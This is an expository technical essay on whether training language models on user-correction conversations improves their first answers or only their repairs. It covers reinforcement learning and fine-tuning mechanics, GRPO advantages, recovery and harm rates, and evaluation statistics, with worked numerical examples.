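# Does Training on User Corrections Improve a Model's First Answers or Only Its Repairs?

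## What a correction conversation contains and what a model could learn from it

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it first on a huge quantity of text and then on examples of the work people want from it. Some of these examples come from conversations with users. Many of these conversations contain a correction, in which the model answers, the user objects, and the model answers again.

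Suppose a user asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The model mistakenly includes 1 and answers 78. The user replies that 1 is not a prime number. The model drops the 1 and correctly answers 77.

Training on this conversation could have two different effects. When someone next asks the question in a new conversation, the model might leave out the 1 and answer 77 without help. Or it might still answer 78 first, but switch to 77 more reliably after someone objects. These effects are easy to confuse because the transcript ends with the right answer either way.

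In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) write x0 for the request, y0 for the first answer and c0 for the feedback. Together these form the extended context x1 = (x0, y0, c0), and the model's reply to x1 is the second answer, y1. The rewards r0 and r1 score y0 and y1 as answers to the original request, so r1 depends on whether y1 answers x0 correctly, not on how well it responds to the tone of c0. In the example, r0 = 0 and r1 = 1.

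The model is a policy π, a probability distribution over replies given the context. The first answer comes from π(· | x0) and the second from π(· | x1). If training raises the probability of 77 given x0, the model has learned to answer correctly the first time, but if training raises that probability only given x1, it has learned only to repair a wrong answer.

### Why the outcome is hard to guess

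The same weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) produce both answers. An update that makes 77 more likely after the user's objection will also change how the model answers before any objection, by an amount that no one can determine from the conversation.

There is a reasonable argument that the benefit should carry over to first answers. The fact that 1 is not prime is useful in both contexts, so if training helps the model learn that fact better, its first answers improve too. But in x1 the user has already stated the fact, so a model can earn the reward r1 just by following objections more closely, which doesn't help in x0, where there is no objection to follow.

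Experiments have found both better and worse first answers, even with the same training method. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two-turn exchanges and then tested its first answers alone. On the logic puzzle Knights and Knaves, it scored 0.352, slightly below the 0.373 of a model trained on single answers. On another puzzle, Binary Matrix, it scored 0.950, while the single-answer model scored 0.125.

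Skill at first answers also doesn't guarantee skill at repair. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model single-turn training, in which it answers once and is rewarded for that answer. When the trained model got a question wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times in about 70% of cases.

Sometimes the feedback adds no information. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The complaint only repeats the request, yet models often do better with such a message in context. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model's distribution in that condition, π(· | x0, c0), the hindsight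 policy. Here the model already had the ability, but the request alone didn't elicit it. This seems a more promising case for improving first answers than one where the user supplies a fact the model lacks.

### How training changes the weights

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gives the model a context and a target reply and adjusts the weights to make each token of that reply more probable. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes two common ways to apply this to a conversation. Developers may train on only the final reply, with everything earlier as context, or on every reply the model gave.

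In the prime-number conversation, training on the final reply teaches the model to give 77 after x1. Training on every reply also teaches it to give 78 after x0, because the wrong first answer becomes a target. Neither method includes the example one would want, in which 77 directly follows the original question.

Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of target answers. The model produces its own answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can check the answer, the score can be 1 if the number extracted from the reply equals 77, or if code passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

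Most of these methods use a policy gradient, which shifts the weights to make a sampled answer more likely if it scored above a reference level, called the baseline, and less likely if it scored below. The shift is proportional to the gap between the score and the baseline, called the advantage.

The methods differ mainly in where the baseline comes from. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which turns up in many of the experiments on corrections, takes it from the model's other attempts at the same prompt. The model answers one prompt several times, and each answer gets the advantage

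A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

as the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek sets out in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Say the model answers the prime-number question eight times and gets 77 twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's value. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the rewards don't differ from their mean and the group teaches nothing.

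Multi-turn training applies the same methods to whole exchanges, usually to maximize r0 + r1. A reward for y1 then acts most directly on π(y1 | x1), the probability of the repair. Credit assignment means deciding which parts of a conversation a reward should strengthen or weaken, including whether any of the reward for y1 should also count for or against y0.

### Kinds of feedback

"Feedback" covers messages that differ enormously in how much they tell the model. In rough order, from least to most:

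| Feedback | Example | What it tells the model | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to check | "Are you sure about that?" | Nothing about correctness, if it follows every answer | Training and deployment; a developer can add it automatically |
| "Try again" | "Try again." | That the answer was wrong, if it follows only wrong answers | Training with an answer key; in deployment, only from someone who noticed the error |
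| Verdict | "Your previous answer was incorrect." | Right or wrong | Training; also deployment, where the model can run tests |
| Written critique | "You counted 1 as a prime." | Where the error lies, and often how to fix it | Mostly training, from an annotator or a second model |
| User's follow-up | Anything | Anything from nothing to the full solution | Deployment, if the user writes back; later training, if the developer keeps the logs |

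How informative the first two are depends more on when they appear than on their wording. Liu, Wang and colleagues' training set-up issues "try again" only after a wrong answer and ends the exchange after a right one, so the phrase always means the answer was wrong. A bare challenge from a user carries no such guarantee, so a model that revises its answer without outside information about whether it was wrong (self-correction, in the literature) risks abandoning a correct one. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), a DeepSeek model kept between 56.6% and 69.1% of its correct answers when users questioned them, depending on how the user phrased the challenge.

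A model should learn more from a critique than from being told only whether its answer was right, and there is some evidence that it does. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) used self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without the feedback as it does when the feedback is in view. Self-distillation from step-by-step critiques scored 16.11 points higher than GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward, but that comparison changes the training method as well as the feedback. In a cleaner comparison, critiques scored 5.27 points higher than self-distillation from a reference solution.

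However, detailed feedback doesn't automatically improve a model's first answers. When Song and colleagues trained a model on Knights and Knaves with ordinary multi-turn GRPO, its first answers differed little whether it had received full critiques or a one-sentence verdict.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the feedback in users' follow-up messages into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and saying how to fix it, and asking for something that was missing. Such feedback is common in longer conversations. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) finds it in 454 of the first 1,000 multi-turn conversations in one public collection of chat logs and 485 of the first 1,000 in another. *PersonaForge* (2026) counts only explicit error signals from users of agents,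 which carry out tasks with software tools, and finds them in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions using a list of correcting phrases.

None of this feedback is in the context when the model writes y0. Song and colleagues distinguish feedback that a deployed model can get on its own, such as the error message from running its code, from feedback that depends on a person. This distinction affects what a developer should want. A coding agent can run its tests and fix three failures before it shows the user anything, so its repair skill improves what the user sees as one answer. For a medical question or a historical date, there is usually no test to run, and the user receives y0 unrevised.

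### Why the first answer matters

People mostly want the right answer the first time, and a correction takes an extra turn even when it works. The larger problem is that someone has to notice the error. Suppose a model answers 60 questions in 100 correctly and repairs nine mistakes in ten when told about them. If users object to every mistake, 96 of the 100 conversations end with a correct answer, but only about 71 do if users object to three mistakes in ten.

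Nobody knows precisely how often users notice errors, but several experiments suggest that they miss many. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. Participants who learned the correct answer after each discussion came to distrust a bad assistant, but those who didn't were persuaded 48% of the time by an assistant that had been consistently wrong, compared with 38% for one that had been consistently right. This suggests that people can tell little about an assistant's accuracy from the conversation alone, but the 48% figure is not an estimate of how often users miss ordinary errors, because the questions were deliberately hard and the assistant was instructed to argue for its assigned answer.

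Fluent answers seem to make this worse. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped saying that they didn't know, and grew more confident. In a study of 308 participants, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that an explanation made people rely more on an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources, or inconsistencies in the explanation, reduced their reliance on wrong answers.

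Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret, because a conversation without a correction is weak evidence that the answer was right. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) covers 9,830 conversations with the company's model Claude. When Claude had produced a document, an app or some other finished-looking piece of work, the share of conversations in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower than in other conversations, and the share in which they pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower. They may have been checking somewhere else. In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, based on interviews with 129 mostly experienced users, 51% described checking against something outside the conversation, such as a source document or a colleague. The barrier to checking that users named most often was lack of expertise in the subject. Errors can therefore go unmentioned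 in the logs because users fix them elsewhere without telling the model, or because they don't know the subject well enough to notice them.

A developer can also mistake better recovery for better answers. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model before and after multi-turn training by placing both versions in identical situations partway through coding tasks and a grid-navigation game. The trained version chose the better next step in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of the game situations. When the researchers inserted a mistake just before the choice, those shares rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. During training on the coding tasks, the reward for finishing the whole task rose by 0.331, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097.

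These mistakes were planted, and a step in the middle of a task differs from a first answer to a user. But the trained version also showed little or no advantage in the early steps of a task, where a first answer would come. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, its lead over the untrained version shrank, and on some tasks the untrained version did better.

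## How to measure first answers and recovery separately

Measuring the two effects separately requires scoring both answers to each question. The rewards r0 and r1 provide these scores. The average of r0 over a test set is first-attempt accuracy, and the average of r1 is second-attempt accuracy.

### Four outcomes and an identity

A question can come out right both times, wrong both times, wrong then right, or right then wrong. Only the last two outcomes change the score, so

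second accuracy = first accuracy + wrong-to-right share − right-to-wrong share,

where both shares are fractions of all the questions in the test. This is bookkeeping, so it holds for every model and every kind of feedback.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) provides an example in its results for one model on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. The model answered 60.0% of the problems (300) correctly on the first attempt. On the second, it corrected its answers to 5.8% of all the problems (29) and changed 1.4% (7) from right to wrong. That gives 60.0 + 5.8 − 1.4 = 64.4% (322), which matches the second-attempt accuracy in the paper's table.

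The recovery rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model repairs. The model missed 200 problems at first and repaired 29 of them, so its recovery rate was 14.5%, although the wrong-to-right share of all problems was only 5.8%. The harm rate is the share of right first answers that the model changes to wrong ones, which was 7 of 300, or 2.3%. Papers sometimes confuse these denominators. Kumar and colleagues quote the 14.5% and then, in the same sentence, describe the 1.4% as a proportion of correct answers, when it is a proportion of all answers.

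Written with the two rates, the identity becomes

change in accuracy = (1 − first accuracy) × recovery rate − first accuracy × harm rate.

This version explains how two models with the same recovery rate can have opposite results. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. At a recovery rate of 35.0%, Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on school-level word problems, while Llama-3.1-70B lost 1.1 points on yes-or-no reading questions. The larger model lost accuracy even though it spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, compared with 19.1% for the smaller one. The smaller model had few right answers to spoil because its initial accuracy was only 17.4%. The larger model started at 89.3% and would have needed a recovery rate of about 46% to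 avoid a loss.

In general, revision raises accuracy only if the recovery rate exceeds the harm rate multiplied by p/(1 − p), where p is first-answer accuracy. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this multiplier is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. So training that improves first answers makes it harder for a second attempt to raise accuracy further, and the gain between attempts can shrink or turn negative even if the model is still as good at repairing errors.

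The totals before and after review don't show how many wrong answers the model repaired or how many right answers it spoiled. Reitich cites an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's score on 200 word problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its own answers. The model could have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17, so its recovery rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

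Every term also depends on a program reading the answers correctly. If the program can't find the final answer in a correct first reply but finds it in the second, it wrongly records a recovery. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns that such format repairs distort first accuracy, the recovery rate and the harm rate. It is worth counting how many first answers were marked wrong only because the program couldn't read them.

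### How better first answers lower the recovery rate

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. Of the 40 misses, 20 are slips, such as a dropped minus sign, and the model repairs 80% of them after feedback. The other 20 are on questions that are hard for it, and it repairs only 10% of those. That makes 16 + 2 = 18 repairs out of 40, a recovery rate of 45%. If only wrong answers get feedback, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one, so it finishes with 78 correct answers.

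Now suppose training teaches the model to avoid 15 of the slips on its first attempt and changes nothing else. The model still repairs 80% of slips and 10% of hard questions, but most of its remaining errors are now on hard questions, so its recovery rate drops to 24%. The last column of the table shows the opposite case, in which training makes the model slip on 15 questions it used to get right.

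| | Before training | 15 fewer slips | 15 more slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 60 | 75 | 45 |
| Slips repaired | 16 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 28 of 35 |
| Hard questions repaired | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Recovery rate | 45% | 24% | 55% |
| Right in the end | 78 | 81 | 75 |

A developer who looked only at the recovery rate would discard the better model and keep the worse one. This is a selection effect, because the model's own first answers determine which questions are in the recovery test.

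Real models show a pattern that looks like this. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, asked three older models to check their answers to 500 word problems. DeepSeek-Chat got 94.0% right at first and repaired 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and repaired 26.8%. By the models' own labels, 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's. That would fit the explanation that the stronger model had only hard errors left. But the labels are unreliable, and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors and repaired five. The 95% confidence interval for its recovery rate runs from 6% to 35% and contains GPT-3.5's entire interval.

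Reitich demonstrates this in a more controlled experiment, in which a model solved arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solution. Reitich used the recovery and harm rates from one set of problems to predict accuracy on another. When both sets had the same mix of simple and deeply nested problems, the prediction was off by 0.8 points on average. When Reitich reweighted the test towards a single level of nesting, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to 3.8 points. A recovery rate therefore depends on the mix of mistakes it was measured on, and training changes that mix.

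### Testing recovery on the same mistakes

To fix this, the developer tests every version of the model on the same mistakes. Before training, the developer collects a set of wrong first answers. Each version then receives the same questions, wrong answers and feedback, and the developer counts the repairs. In the example above, the model would repair 45% of the mistakes both before and after training, because its skill at repairing each kind of mistake hasn't changed.

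A model that has learned to avoid a mistake may also repair it more easily, because it now knows the answer. Asking the model the same questions in fresh conversations, without feedback, helps identify these cases. If it answers 15 of them correctly, its repairs on those 15 are weak evidence of how it uses feedback.

The measured repair rate also depends on whose mistakes are in the test set. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pairs of wrong and right answers and tracked its repairs during training. Its repair rate rose on a fixed set of first answers from the original model but fell on the first answers it was now producing itself. Their programming results show the same gap. A model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as the 60.6% repaired by a model trained with their own method. When each model revised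 its own programs on a different test, the pair-trained model's score fell by 1.8 points and the other model's rose by 12.2.

How the error is presented can also change the result. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), models produced far more words like "wait" when an error appeared as someone else's than when it appeared in their own output (179.5% more on one set of problems). The wrong answer should therefore be presented as the model's own earlier reply. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tests models both on a common set of flawed solutions and on flawed versions of their own solutions. This seems the right approach, because the common set lets models be compared on the same errors, and the model's own mistakes are the ones users will meet.

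### Success within k turns and pass@k

Many experiments allow more than two attempts and report success@k, the share of questions that the model solves within k turns of one conversation. Pass@k is the share that it answers correctly at least once in k separate conversations, with one answer in each. Both equal first-attempt accuracy at k = 1, but for larger k either can be much higher than the other.

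A model that guesses at random among four options has a 1 − (3/4)² = 44% chance of finding the right one in two independent guesses. In a conversation, "try again" rules out the first guess, so the model succeeds within two turns 50% of the time. Within four turns it always succeeds, compared with 68% of the time for four independent guesses, even though it is still guessing at random. By contrast, a model that has a 30% chance of answering correctly but repeats its answer whenever someone tells it to try again succeeds 83% of the time in five independent tries, but only 30% of the time in five turns.

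Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy that can see its earlier attempts does at least as well as the best policy that can't, because it could always ignore them. This theorem covers only the best possible policies, and actual models often do worse when they can see their failed attempts. In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026), a specialised theorem-proving model solved 34 of 137 problems by starting afresh and only 12 when it saw its failed attempt together with a correct diagnosis. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) finds that two small coding models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, scored 6 to 7 points lower when they could see their own failed program than when they started again without seeing it.

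Other results favour conversation over independent tries. On one benchmark of 28 tasks in *Seq@K* (2026), independent tries solved at most about 14%, while five attempts with feedback solved 50%. The number of tries also matters. With a small model on contest mathematics, *ReAPO* (2026) reports that independent tries did slightly better when there were only a few, but pairs of linked attempts matched the success rate of 2,048 independent tries with about 1.7 times fewer answers.

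It is a mistake to score one model by success@k and another by pass@k and credit the difference to training. Liu, Wang and colleagues did this when they compared their multi-turn model with a single-turn baseline, although they also report first-turn success separately. In *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) criticise that comparison and score both kinds of model on both metrics. However, they measured pass@8 at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token, so the eight supposedly independent tries come out nearly identical. The result is probably closer to first-attempt accuracy than to what pass@8 usually measures.

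An unbiased estimate of pass@5 from ten sampled answers is one minus the chance that five of them, drawn without replacement, are all wrong. If three of the ten are right, the estimate is 1 − 21/252 = 92%. The simpler formula, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this formula is consistently too low.

Success@k is cumulative, so even when calculated correctly it doesn't show which turn improved. A model that solves 70% of problems at first and another 10% later has the same success@5 as one that solves 40% at first and 40% later, but a user who reads only the first answer gets a right one far more often from the first model. Subtracting each turn's total from the next shows how much each revision added. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures needed to do this. With ordinary written feedback from GPT-5-mini,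 which stood in for a human expert, one tested model's cumulative accuracy on hard mathematics rose from 55.0% to 68.4%, 73.8% and 76.6% over the first three revisions. The model therefore repaired 30% of the remaining errors on the first revision, 17% on the second and 11% on the third. When GPT-5-mini instead edited the mistake inside the answer and the tested model continued from there, accuracy after nine revisions was 92.8%, compared with 86.2% with written feedback. Both methods started from the same first answers, so none of that difference comes from first-attempt accuracy.

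### How much of the gain comes from feedback

A rising success@k also doesn't show that the model used the feedback, since extra attempts help by themselves. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of extra attempts. They had 13 open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, each act both as a student, which solves problems, and as a teacher, which comments on wrong solutions. The student had up to ten attempts and stopped once it was right, so accuracy could not fall as attempts were added.

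The problems came from four sources: olympiad mathematics (Omni-MATH), competitive programming (Codeforces), language puzzles (BBEH Linguini) and puzzles about patterns in coloured grids (ARC-AGI-1). Teachers didn't see the correct answers, but they did see test results for programs and a report of mismatches for grids. Cupiał and colleagues compared three conditions. In unguided retry, the student was only told to revise its solution. In self-feedback, the student model also wrote the comments. In the third condition, the student was paired with the teacher that led to its highest final score. The table shows average gains between the first and tenth attempts, in percentage points.

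| Problems | Unguided retry | Self-feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Codeforces | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| BBEH Linguini | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Unguided retry produced 43% to 56% of the gain that students made with their best teacher. Self-feedback added only 1.5 to 6.0 points on average to the gain from retry, but its effect varied widely. On Omni-MATH, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's gain from 24.6 to 53.1 points but cut GPT-OSS-120B's from 14.3 to 6.6.

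The best teacher's reported advantage is probably somewhat too large, because Cupiał and colleagues picked that teacher after seeing the results, and the highest of 13 scores will usually include some luck. On the grid puzzles, Gemma4-31B got 10.5% of its first answers right in the retry condition and 53.3% in the self-feedback condition. A student's first-answer accuracy should be about the same in every condition, because first answers come before any feedback. Something other than feedback must have differed between those runs, so I would put little weight on that row of the table.

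Much of the gain also comes early. Averaged over all student-teacher pairs, the second attempt accounted for 30.5% to 58.1% of the ten-attempt gain, depending on the problems, and the first five attempts accounted for 70.8% to 86.8%. A test with only two attempts therefore captures a good part of the effect. Cupiał and colleagues add that a very large jump at the second attempt can be a sign of format repair, so some of those answers are worth reading.

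Their results also confirm that first answers and recovery are separate skills. On Codeforces, GPT-OSS-120B solved 68.3% of the problems on the first attempt and Gemma4-31B solved 57.5%, but after ten attempts Gemma4-31B reached 91.1% and GPT-OSS-120B about 81%. The selection effect is unlikely to explain this reversal. It can give the model with better first answers a lower recovery rate, but in the worked example that model still finished ahead.

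### How large a difference has to be

Suppose two models each answer 500 problems and get about 60% right. The standard error of each score, the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 points. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, about 3.1 points. A difference has to reach about 6 points to pass the usual 5% significance test. For a 2-point difference to pass, each model would have to answer about 4,600 problems.

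A paired comparison is more precise with the same data. When both models answer the same questions, those that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose the new model solves 45 problems that the old one missed, and the old one solves 25 that the new one missed. The new model is ahead by 20 problems out of 500, or 4 points. The standard error is roughly the square root of the number of disagreements divided by the number of problems, √70 / 500, or 1.7 points. The lead is more than twice its standard error, but an unpaired analysis would not have distinguished it from noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends it wherever practicable. The method requires the result for each question, which published tables rarely include.

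How much pairing helps depends on how often the models agree. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For 500 problems and accuracy near 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points with pairing and 3.1 without it.

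Sampling several answers to each question and averaging their scores can reduce the error further. Wang distinguishes noise due to variation in the model's answers from noise due to the choice of questions, and averaging removes only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model scoring near 50% must lead by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, or by 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. These figures don't account for variation between training runs, where a different random seed would produce a different model.

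Recovery rates are noisier than accuracies because they are calculated only from the questions the model missed. The 14.5% recovery rate in the MATH example was measured on 200 problems and has a standard error of 2.5 points. As first answers improve, the model misses fewer questions and the standard error grows, which is another reason to use a fixed set of mistakes.

Small contest sets are therefore a poor basis for judging a training method. The most popular is AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 points. At 60% accuracy, the standard error of one run is about 9 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points on small mathematics sets when only the random seed changes. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) records scores from 30% to 70% across 50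 runs of one model on AIME 2025.

Averaging over more runs makes a score more stable. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.8 points for an average of 16 runs on AIME 2024 and 0.7 points for an average of 64. But every run uses the same 30 problems, and the other model might score higher on a different 30. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation research, also reports that some models have partly memorised the AIME 2024 problems, and that even a random training signal can raise scores on Qwen models. Recovery is measured on even fewer problems. At 60% accuracy, 30 problems leave only 12 wrong first answers, so one extra repair raises the recovery rate by more than 8 points.

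## How the reward reaches the first answer, or fails to

When a correction conversation ends well, the success is most obviously due to the second answer. How much of the reward reaches the first answer depends on which tokens the developer trains on, when the conversation stops and how much reward a late success receives. A short derivation explains much of this. It gives the direction and strength of the push on the first answer, but these are calculations and don't show how much a real model changes.

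### The gradient of a two-turn exchange

The probability of a whole exchange is the product of the probabilities of the first answer, the feedback and the second answer:

π(y0 | x0) × P(c0 | x0, y0) × π(y1 | x1).

Suppose the developer wants to raise the expected total reward, J = E[r0 + r1]. The gradient of J is the expected value of the reward times the gradient of the log-probability of the exchange. The feedback term doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it drops out:

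∇J = E[(r0 + r1) × (∇log π(y0 | x0) + ∇log π(y1 | x1))].

Multiplying this out gives four products, and one of them is zero on average. By the time the model writes y1, r0 is already fixed. A fixed number times ∇log π(y1 | x1) averages to zero, because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to 1 whatever the weights are. That leaves

∇J = E[(r0 + r1) ∇log π(y0 | x0) + r1 ∇log π(y1 | x1)].

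The first answer's tokens are therefore weighted by r0 + r1, and the second answer's tokens by r1 alone. A developer can also pass back only a fraction g of the later reward, which gives the first answer's tokens the weight r0 + g·r1. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) applies this rule to any number of turns, multiplying a later reward by g once for each turn it is passed back.

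Reward can affect the first answer in three ways here. The most direct is through the first answer's own reward, r0, which is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

Another is the credit passed back from the second turn, g·r1. This favours any first answer that tends to lead to a right second one, even if the first is wrong. Suppose the model repairs its answer to the prime-number question 95% of the time when it first gives a list that wrongly includes 1, but only half the time when it first gives just a wrong number. Passed-back credit favours the list, so it can teach a model to make mistakes that are easy to correct.

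The last route is spillover through the shared weights. After a small training step of size η on the second answer, the log-probability of any reply y to the original question changes by roughly

η × A1 × [∇log π(y1 | x1) · ∇log π(y | x0)],

where A1 is the second answer's advantage. The dot product in brackets is positive if both replies become more likely under similar changes to the weights, and negative if the changes conflict. Nothing in the reward controls its sign. Spillover can be substantial: when Kumar and colleagues trained only on second answers, first answers improved too. But their second prompt contained just the draft and a general instruction to fix any error. Spillover may well be weaker when a user's correction supplies the missing fact.

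### Fine-tuning on the last answer or on all of them

Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so the developer controls the first answer's weight with a loss mask, a list of ones and zeros that determines which tokens count:

loss = −m0 log π(y0 | x0) − m1 log π(y1 | x1).

When m0 = 0 and m1 = 1, training on a corrected conversation affects the model's first answers only through spillover from the repair. When both are 1, the wrong first answer gets the same weight as its repair.

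When a developer trains on every reply in a conversation, the effect on first answers depends on which conversations the developer keeps. Suppose a model answers 20% of a certain kind of question correctly at first, and repairs 90% of its wrong answers after feedback. Out of 100 conversations, 20 are right at once, 72 are right after a correction and 8 end wrong. A natural filter keeps the 92 that end with a right answer. Only 20 of those 92 have a correct first answer, so a model that learned to match the first answers perfectly would be right at first about 22% of the time, up from 20%. If the developer keeps only the 72 corrected conversations, every first answer in the training data is wrong, and training pushes first-attempt accuracy towards zero.

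Training on only the last reply of each of the 92 conversations works much better. In the 20 conversations where the first answer was right, it is also the last reply, so it stays in the loss, and every first answer the model trains on is correct. However, those 20 conversations needed no correction, and the 72 corrected ones still affect the first answer only through spillover.

### When a late success pays as much as an early one

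Many reinforcement learning set-ups end the exchange at the first right answer and give a reward of 1 whichever turn it comes on. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Du and Fu, 2025) does this so that the model can explore freely in its early attempts. Song and colleagues maximize the sum of the rewards over all turns, but by default they also end the exchange at the first success, so each exchange can earn only one reward of 1.

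Suppose the first answer is right with probability p = 0.2, and the model repairs a wrong one with probability q = 0.9. A right first answer earns 1, and a wrong one earns 0.9 on average after repair. Being right at once is therefore worth only 1 − q = 0.1 more than being wrong, compared with 1.0 more in single-turn training, where a wrong answer earns nothing. The slope of the expected reward, J = p + (1 − p)q, with respect to p is also 1 − q, so multi-turn training pushes first-attempt accuracy up only a tenth as strongly as single-turn training does.

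This incentive weakens as training succeeds. If the model learns to repair 99% of its errors, a correct first answer earns only 0.01 more reward on average than a wrong one. Better feedback also shrinks this advantage. If a bare verdict leads to a repair 30% of the time and a full critique 90% of the time, replacing verdicts with critiques cuts the advantage from 0.7 to 0.1. This may partly explain why richer critiques did little for first answers in Song and colleagues' ordinary multi-turn runs. Extra turns weaken the incentive too. If each retry succeeds with probability q, the advantage with k turns is (1 − q)^(k − 1), so even at q = 0.3, five turns reduce it to 0.24.

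Chung and colleagues partly remedy this by choosing the number of allowed attempts at random from one to five, so a fifth of the questions allow only one. If every retry succeeded with probability 0.9, these single-attempt questions would supply about 90% of the total incentive for right first answers. But the prompt includes the number of attempts remaining, so a model could learn to be careful only when it has one attempt. Chung and colleagues intend this, but real users don't normally specify how many attempts the model has.

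Another remedy is to ask for a second answer even when the first is right, and to set the reward to r0 + r1. A right first answer that the model keeps then earns 2, while a wrong one still earns 0.9 on average, so the gap rises to 1.1. If the model changes a share h of its right answers to wrong ones, the gap is 2 − h − q. This method requires a second answer to every question and feedback that makes sense after a right answer.

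### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation enlarges small differences. In single-turn training with p = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4, so the gap of 1.0 becomes 2.5. In the multi-turn case, 92% of exchanges end in success and the standard deviation is 0.27, so the gap of 0.1 becomes 0.37. The difference between the two kinds of training shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of about seven. (These figures are for a large group.)

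When one final reward covers every turn, every token the model wrote gets the same advantage. *MURPHY* (2025), a method for training models to fix their own code, treats this as the natural way to extend GRPO to several turns. In the example, an exchange that is right at once gets +0.29, and so does one that is wrong and then right, including the tokens of its wrong first answer. An exchange that fails twice gets −3.39. Training therefore reinforces nine in ten wrong first answers. The average advantage for a wrong first answer is −0.07, which is negative only because the penalty for the tenth is so large.

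All eight exchanges succeed in 51% of groups (0.92⁸), and the model learns nothing from those groups. In single-turn training, only 17% of groups are all right or all wrong.

Restricting the update to the last answer stops training from reinforcing wrong first answers, but in this set-up it also slightly weakens the incentive to get the first answer right. A right first answer ends the exchange, so it is also the last answer and keeps its +0.29. The mask removes every wrong first answer from the update, including those followed by a failed repair, whose −3.39 was the only penalty on wrong first answers. The gap between right and wrong first answers therefore drops from 0.37 to 0.29. In general the mask multiplies this gap by 1 − p, where p is the first-answer accuracy, so at 80% accuracy only a fifth of the gap remains.

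Liu, Song and colleagues compared the two versions and found that updating on all answers worked better than updating on only the last one, which they considered counterintuitive. The lost penalties are one possible explanation.

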